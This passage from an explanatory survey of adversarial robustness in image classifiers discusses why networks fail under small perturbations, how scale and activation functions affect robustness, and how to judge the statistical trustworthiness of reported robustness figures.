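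The measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because samples can be far apart even when the classes overlap. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, two random examples from opposite classes typically differ by more than 5 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, far more than the attacker's 0.06, yet the conflict remains. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole distributions, while their measurements cover only actual images. They add that other researchers estimated the unavoidable robust error on standard datasets to be zero at the usual budgets.

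They also found large gaps between training and test accuracy in the most robust models. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed these gaps for two training methods and improved both ordinary and robust test accuracy. This again suggests poor generalisation. The definition of robustness also matters. Bunzel cites a 2022 paper in which Pang and colleagues argue that a proper definition could reconcile accuracy and robustness.

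Even if the conflict is real, it explains the loss of ordinary accuracy better than it explains the remaining errors under attack. The robust classifier in the constructed problem loses no accuracy under attack, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues' model loses 20 percentage points.

### Errors are close in high dimensions

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a rare error can be close to almost every point. Take an image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each component. Suppose the model misclassifies a share q of the noisy copies, and its boundary near the image is flat. The errors then fill a half-space, everything on one side of the boundary, and the ℓ2 distance from the original image to the boundary is

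−σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function used earlier for randomised smoothing. At an error rate of 1%, the distance is 2.33σ. A noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image typically lies √3,072 · σ, or about 55σ, from the original. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy, 99% of which the model gets right.

Making errors rarer hardly moves the boundary:

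| Error rate under noise | ℓ2 distance to a flat boundary | With σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33σ | 0.23 |
| 0.01% | 3.72σ | 0.37 |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 0.48 |

The distances can be even smaller under ℓ∞. If all components have equal weight, an ℓ2 distance of 0.23 corresponds to a change of only 0.0042 in each component, or about one brightness step. For such a boundary to be 8/255 away, the error rate under noise would have to be about 10⁻⁶⁷.

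A real boundary may curve away from the image, which puts the nearest error further away than the formula gives. But for a boundary of any shape, a standard theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far the noisy copies can be from an error. If the model misclassifies 1% of the copies, at least half of all the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65σ.

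Gilmer and colleagues studied this effect on an artificial dataset in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018). Schmidt and colleagues summarize the result as showing that even a small ordinary error rate on that dataset leads to a large error rate under attack. Ford and colleagues (2019) described adversarial examples as a natural consequence of errors on noisy images.

The main difficulty with this argument is that it may also apply to human vision, yet people easily recognise most of the images that fool a network. Schmidt and colleagues raise this objection against a related result, which sets limits on the robustness of every classifier. In their own Gaussian problem, the ordinary error rate can be practically zero while the robust error rate is still large, so rare errors on ordinary data can't fully explain the lack of robustness.

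### How much of image space a class fills

A newer geometric account compares networks with natural images directly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of all inputs to which a network gives a certain label with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill:

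dimension = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

where the variances are those along the main directions of spread. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36 / 18 = 2, because one direction accounts for most of the spread.

In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robustness, the region assigned to each class extends along about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions. In the most robust networks, it extends along about 250, while natural images of one class span about 10. If the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, any picture of a ship is likely to be near it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions had higher robust accuracy, and random noise lay further from their regions.

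This is a correlation, since nobody reduced the dimension directly to test whether robustness increased. The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a confidence of only 60% to 70%, so inputs classified with 90% confidence are more unusual for them than for an ordinary network. One network with 43% robust accuracy still had regions of about 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions, so a model can gain considerable robustness while its classes fill much of image space.

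Salvatore and colleagues also calculate distances for an idealised region, an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid gains dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50, or from about 22 to about 7 in length. This supports the direction of the effect. But the largest change allowed at 8/255 has a length of only 1.74, so the calculation doesn't show why errors lie within the standard budget.

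### Would larger models and more data be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far scale could take adversarial training. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. With few exceptions, each network saw each image once. They then fitted formulas to the loss, the simplest of which is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

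Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but E remains no matter how large they get. In the full formula, E also depends on the quality of the generated images.

The fitted formulas showed that earlier researchers had used models too large for their datasets. With good data, the best use of ten times as much computation is to make both the model and the dataset about three times larger. A network with 79 million parameters, sized this way, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for a 267-million-parameter network that used the same amount of computation. The study's best result, 73.71%, came from a larger run.

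Further scaling improves robust accuracy slowly. The formula predicts that it levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors. Their best model took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations.

The prediction deserves caution because it extrapolates beyond the data by a factor of nearly a billion and comes from one family of networks, one dataset and one training method. A better method could change every constant in the formula. The prediction suggests that today's method scales badly, but it doesn't establish a limit on what any classifier could do.

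### Attacked images that people also misread

To find out why the predicted ceiling lies below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The three people then labelled the originals and did about 25% better.

If people also labeled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the predicted ceiling, although that could be a coincidence. The figure also doesn't measure human robustness, because AutoAttack chose the changes to fool the network, not people.

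The team classed 727 of the images as invalid. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers made the same mistake, because the attack had made the image look like another class. In the rest, the labellers could see no clear object.

So the standard budget doesn't always preserve the true label, though its users intended it to. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The other 1,902 errors, about 72% of the total, are on images that people can still read. Only three people, all from the research team, judged the images, so the exact split is uncertain, but invalid images clearly don't explain most of the errors.

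### Later results on scale

Later evidence on scale mostly concerns other kinds of attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested image models with random perturbations, masks, inserted objects, corruptions and changes of style. It found that the average attack success rate, in percent, followed

141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

By this formula, a model with ten times as many parameters fails about 13 points less often. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, another version of the study, estimates the gain from ten times as much training data at only about 3 points. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets did better than others trained on much larger ones.

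None of these attacks follows the model's gradient to the nearest error, so we can infer little about minimum distances from the formula. In language modeling, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie et al., 2025) found that larger models were not consistently more robust unless they had explicit safety training.

### The curvature of a network's units

Small changes to the architecture can bring gains as large as those from much more computation. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, studied the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. They varied how sharply this function bends, measured by its largest second derivative. A ReLU has a corner at zero, so its curvature there is effectively infinite. One of their smooth alternatives is

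x / (1 + e^(−αx))

which has a maximum curvature of α/2. As α grows, the curve approaches a ReLU.

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the activation function's maximum curvature was between 4 and 10. This held for two architectures, three training methods, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the best version of the function reached 54.8%, compared with 51.7% for GELU, the best of the common activation functions, and 51.4% for ReLU. Ordinary accuracy rose as well, from 85.2% with ReLU to 87.2%.

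Yu and colleagues suggest that too little curvature in the activation function makes the network nearly linear, and that too much makes the loss change sharply when the weights change. Other researchers have linked this sharpness to poor generalisation, but Yu and colleagues measured it only on networks trained without attacks, so the mechanism is unconfirmed for adversarially trained ones. They also trained each setting only once. Curvature can't be the only property that matters, because ELU has the highest maximum curvature (1.0) of the common smooth activation functions but the lowest robust accuracy (43.1%).

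### Which explanations predict that better attacks will find closer errors?

Most of these explanations concern the true distance from an input to its nearest error, so they would hold even if every attack were perfect. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian problem, the classifier is linear, so an attacker can calculate the nearest error exactly, and that error is close because the weights are noisy. The conflict between accuracy and robustness, the shortage of data and the limits of scale also explain where the boundary actually is. They predict that models will keep making errors within the perturbation budget, but not that current attacks have missed any.

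Adversarial training can be expected to miss some errors, because it penalises only those that its own attack finds, and Bartoldson and colleagues used just ten steps of PGD per image. The effect appears to be small on models of this kind. Bartoldson and colleagues note that 40 steps of PGD usually give a robust accuracy only about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

The geometric argument can show that an attack failed to find the closest errors. If a model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, at least half of all the copies must have an error within an ℓ2 distance of 2.33σ, provided the attack may use pixel values outside the legal range. If an attack on the noisy copies then gives a median distance of 4σ, it missed closer errors. This test can't show whether an attack on the original images missed closer errors, and a median below 2.33σ doesn't prove that the attack found the closest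 ones.

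## How far should a reported robustness figure be trusted?

A published robust accuracy can be wrong because the tester used a limited number of images, or because the attack missed errors on those images. A small sample can make the figure too high or too low, and testing more images helps correct this. Missed errors always make the figure too high, however many images the tester uses.

### Sampling error

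Suppose a model withstands an attack on 670 of 1,000 randomly chosen images. With p for the share of images and n for their number, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.67 × 0.33 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0149

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2.9 points, in each direction. On a much larger set of similar images, the model's accuracy under the same attack could plausibly be between 64% and 70%. With 100 images the interval is ±9.2 points, and with the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 it is ±0.9.

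An interval of ±2.9 points is wider than most gaps between strong attacks. For example, AutoAttack and the largest minimum-norm ensembles differed by 0.2 points on average at the standard ℓ∞ budgets.

The interval also doesn't account for adversarial examples the attack missed. If a better attack could break another 50 of the 1,000 images, robust accuracy on the full set would be at most 62%, which is below the whole interval.

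Attacking every test image can take too much computation. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) describes a shortcut for models whose logit margin closely tracks the distance to the nearest error. The tester attacks 500 random images and finds the margin that best separates the robust ones from the rest. The estimated robust accuracy is the share of all 10,000 images that the model classifies correctly with a margin above that threshold. The estimates came close to the leaderboard figures for such models, but they can be wrong if the attack fails to find errors near some of the 500 images.

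### Comparing two attacks or two models

A difference between two attacks on the same model and images can be worth reporting even if it is much smaller than 2.9 points. Suppose that, on 1,000 images, attack A breaks ten that attack B misses, and B breaks two that A misses. A's lead of 0.8 points is certain for these images, because anyone can check the errors. A better estimate of the model's robustness counts all twelve images as broken, along with those that both attacks break.

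Sampling error matters only if the tester wants to know which attack would do better on new images. Even then, the images on which the attacks agree cancel out, leaving only the 10 + 2 on which they disagree. The standard error of the difference is about √(10 + 2) / 1,000, or 0.35 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of ±0.7 points.

Two models usually disagree on many more images. Suppose one model withstands the attack on 66 images where the other fails, and the other on 54 where the first fails. The lead is 1.2 points, but the interval is now ±2.1, so the order could easily reverse on new images. The next table shows how the intervals shrink as the number of images grows:

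| Images | One model at 67% | Two models, separate images | Two models that disagree on 12% of the same images | Two attacks that disagree on 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±2.9 | ±4.1 | ±2.1 | ±0.7 |
| 5,000 | ±1.3 | ±1.8 | ±1.0 | ±0.3 |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 | ±1.3 | ±0.7 | ±0.2 |

The disagreement rates are invented, but testing two models on the same images almost always gives a narrower interval than testing them on separate images. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which covers the same statistics for language models, explains that this happens whenever the two models tend to fail on the same items.

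Among the CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested on 1,000 images, the top three had 67.8%, 67.8% and 66.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. If these models disagree on about 12% of the images, the differences are too small to rank them. The two highest best-known robust accuracies on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 73.71% and 73.10%, differ by 61 images out of 10,000. Chance could explain that gap unless the two models disagree on fewer than about 970 images.

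*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that one error bar per model can't generally settle every comparison on a leaderboard, because the noise depends on which two models are being compared.

### Rejecting a defence after a cheap attack

When a tester extends one of the ensembles from Scionis and colleagues, the extra queries can lower the model's robustness curve but never raise it. If a new defence already has a lower curve after 4,000 queries than an old one has after 12,000, the tester can reject it and skip the remaining 8,000 queries.

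The example compares two CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞. At 8/255, the new candidate, trained for three norms, has 36.0% robust accuracy after 4,000 queries, while the established model, trained for ℓ∞, has 66.7% after 12,000 queries. The candidate's robust accuracy is also lower at every other budget.

Higher robust accuracy after fewer queries doesn't necessarily mean a model is more robust. Under ℓ1, one CIFAR-10 model had 11.4% robust accuracy after 4,000 queries, while another had 10.4% after 12,000. When the first model also received 12,000 queries, its accuracy fell to 9.5%.

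Scionis and colleagues conclude from the ℓ∞ example that the rejected model is less robust at every perturbation size. The rule shows only that the rejected model would still rank lower after 12,000 queries. The established model's curve is also an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. Suppose a tester rejects a new defence with 50% robust accuracy because an old one has 60%, but the old one scores that high only because it masks its gradients. If an adaptive attack later reduces the old defence to 20%, the new one may turn out to be better. This is unlikely for the two models in the ℓ∞ example, because AutoAttack, which includes a black-box attack, gives the established model almost the same figure.

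A proof could establish that the old defence is more robust than the new one. For example, if the old defence has a certified accuracy of 55% and an attack has already reduced the new one's accuracy to 50% on the same images, no future attack can reverse their ranking on those images.

Both models must be attacked under the same norm and on the same images. Otherwise, the new model may score lower only because its images were harder. If both were tested on a different set of images, a gap of 30 points would almost certainly remain, but a gap of one point might not.

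### The 2019 guidelines and later additions

Carlini and colleagues wrote their guidelines because so many published defences had failed under better tests. They ask developers to begin with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness. Critics also have to stay within the threat model. If a developer claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an error caused by a larger change is useful to know about but doesn't disprove the claim.

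The guidelines then give advice on the attacks themselves:

- Attack the complete defence, with a loss and settings chosen for it. The default settings of even the best attacks were developed on earlier defences.
- Use attacks that work differently, including one without gradients, one that uses only the predicted label, and one that reuses adversarial examples from a similar model.
- Don't test only with the attack used in training, because the model may have overfitted to it.
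- Double the number of steps and check that the attack doesn't succeed more often. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.
- Compare a new defence with the lowest figure anyone has found for an earlier one. If later work reduced a claimed 99% to 80%, the figure to beat is 80%.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list blindly, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences, such as Mądry and colleagues', miss some.

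Pintor and colleagues note that 13 defences published after the guidelines still had overestimated robustness, which they attribute to the difficulty of applying the advice. They propose six automatic checks for signs that an attack is failing.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, add a more active test, which plants an error for the attack to find:

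1. Take an image and draw random points around it, some well inside the perturbation budget and some exactly at its edge.
2. Keep the network up to its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups. Skip the image if the separation isn't perfect.
3. Run the original attack on the new classifier. Every point at the edge counts as an error within the budget, so a good attack should find one.
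4. Try a similar number of random points. If they succeed as well, the test was too easy.

The original attacks failed this test on 11 of 13 published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11. Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two with stronger attacks. They compare a failed test to a gap in a mathematical proof, because the defence may still work but its evaluation gives no reason to believe so.

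### What a good report contains

Together, the guidelines and the later findings suggest what a reader should look for:

| In the report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | The defence may cost more accuracy than it is worth |
| Several norms, with the share of images that withstand all of them | A model can be robust in one norm and fragile in another |
| A curve that runs until accuracy reaches zero | Rankings change with the budget, and a curve that levels off exposes a failed attack |
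| The number of images and of queries per image | Few images make the figure imprecise, and few queries make it too high |
| Separate images for tuning | The best of many attempts is partly luck |
| A check that more steps change nothing | The attack may have stopped too early |
| An attack designed for the defence | Standard attacks can miss nearly every error |
| A certified bound, where possible | No later attack can lower it |

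Separate tuning images matter most when developers choose between versions of a defence. Suppose ten versions are equally robust and any two disagree on 12% of the 1,000 test images. The highest-scoring version will, on average, score about 1.2 percentage points above its true robustness by chance. Testers who claim that an attack works well in general should also try it on models they didn't use for tuning, as Scionis and colleagues did with their 13 held-out models. But an error on a test image counts against the model even if the tester tuned the attack on that image.

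Certified bounds remain hard to get for models that weren't trained for certification. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, report that leading verifiers could need up to five minutes per image to settle at most 80% of images on a small adversarially trained network. They therefore recommend building certification into training. Even certified accuracy has sampling error, because each proof covers only one image.

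An AutoAttack figure reported alone is much more trustworthy for a standard adversarially trained model, tested at its training norm and budget, than for a defence that relies on randomness, purification or an unusual architecture.

### Do small ℓp changes matter for security?

Even an exact robust accuracy might have little to do with real attackers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes that people can't notice, and found no compelling example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch, and someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

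They also attacked the digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues, then the strongest defence against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. When they changed only background pixels, with no limit on the size of the changes, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero, although the digits were still easy to read. Drawing random lines across the image also worked well. This attack needed no knowledge of the model and took a median of six attempts.

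Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. The average defended model on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard classifies 87.5% of unaltered images correctly, so this takes about eight tries. A comparable undefended model classifies about 95% correctly and takes about twenty tries, so by this measure the defence makes the system easier to attack.

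Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees in a separate passage. He argues that ordinary test images may not reflect the conditions in which people use a model, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers appear. If an undefended model scores 95% on ordinary images and 0% under attack, while a defended one scores 87% and 60%, the defended model makes fewer errors overall once attacks make up more than about 12% of inputs. For one real defence, the paper puts this threshold at 7.1%.

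Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) object in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack's changes are too easy to detect. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network and trained a simple detector on the frequency patterns of the resulting images. AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but the detector caught all of its images while missing 53% of DeepFool's and 43% of Carlini–Wagner's. AutoAttack still did worse than other attacks when they adjusted its budget, and its images were easier to detect at higher resolutions.

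These results are weak evidence about leaderboard figures, because the networks had no adversarial training. Their nearest errors are typically far closer than 8/255, so AutoAttack made much larger changes than necessary, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner searched for small ones. On an adversarially trained model, the nearest error is often around 8/255 or further away, and a minimum-norm attack might be as easy to detect as AutoAttack. The attacks also weren't designed to evade the detector. According to Carlini and colleagues, withstanding an attacker who doesn't know about the defence is a bare minimum.

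### What failing the test shows

According to Gilmer and colleagues, the inventors of the ℓp test, who included Goodfellow, deliberately chose a simple problem that was easy to evaluate and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder ones. So far, the best solutions have mostly optimised the test itself and don't seem to carry over.

Mangal and colleagues defend the test as a minimal requirement. They accept that it imposes limits that real attackers don't face, and that it also gives attackers full control of every pixel. But nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same to a person" that could replace it. If a second model judged similarity, an attacker could fool both models at once. Research on language models lacks a comparable formal definition, and *Position* (2025) argues that its security problems are less clearly defined, which makes progress harder to track.

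The strongest reason to care about ℓp errors, even when there is no attacker, may be that they show a classifier has learned to tell classes apart by features that don't define them. Mangal and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Tennis balls often appear with dogs in the training images, but no person would use one to tell the two animals apart. An adversarial perturbation is an even clearer case, because it means nothing to a person and still changes the label.

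Robust accuracy doesn't show that a model categorizes images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four ImageNet classifiers with 42% to 62% robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers disagreed, usually with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The classifiers matched a person's choice 49% to 51% of the time, while the majority vote of the other participants matched it 85% to 87%.

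An average of 50% follows from the design, since one classifier in each pair must disagree with the person. The experiment did show that none of the four classifiers stood out, not even the most robust one. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time.
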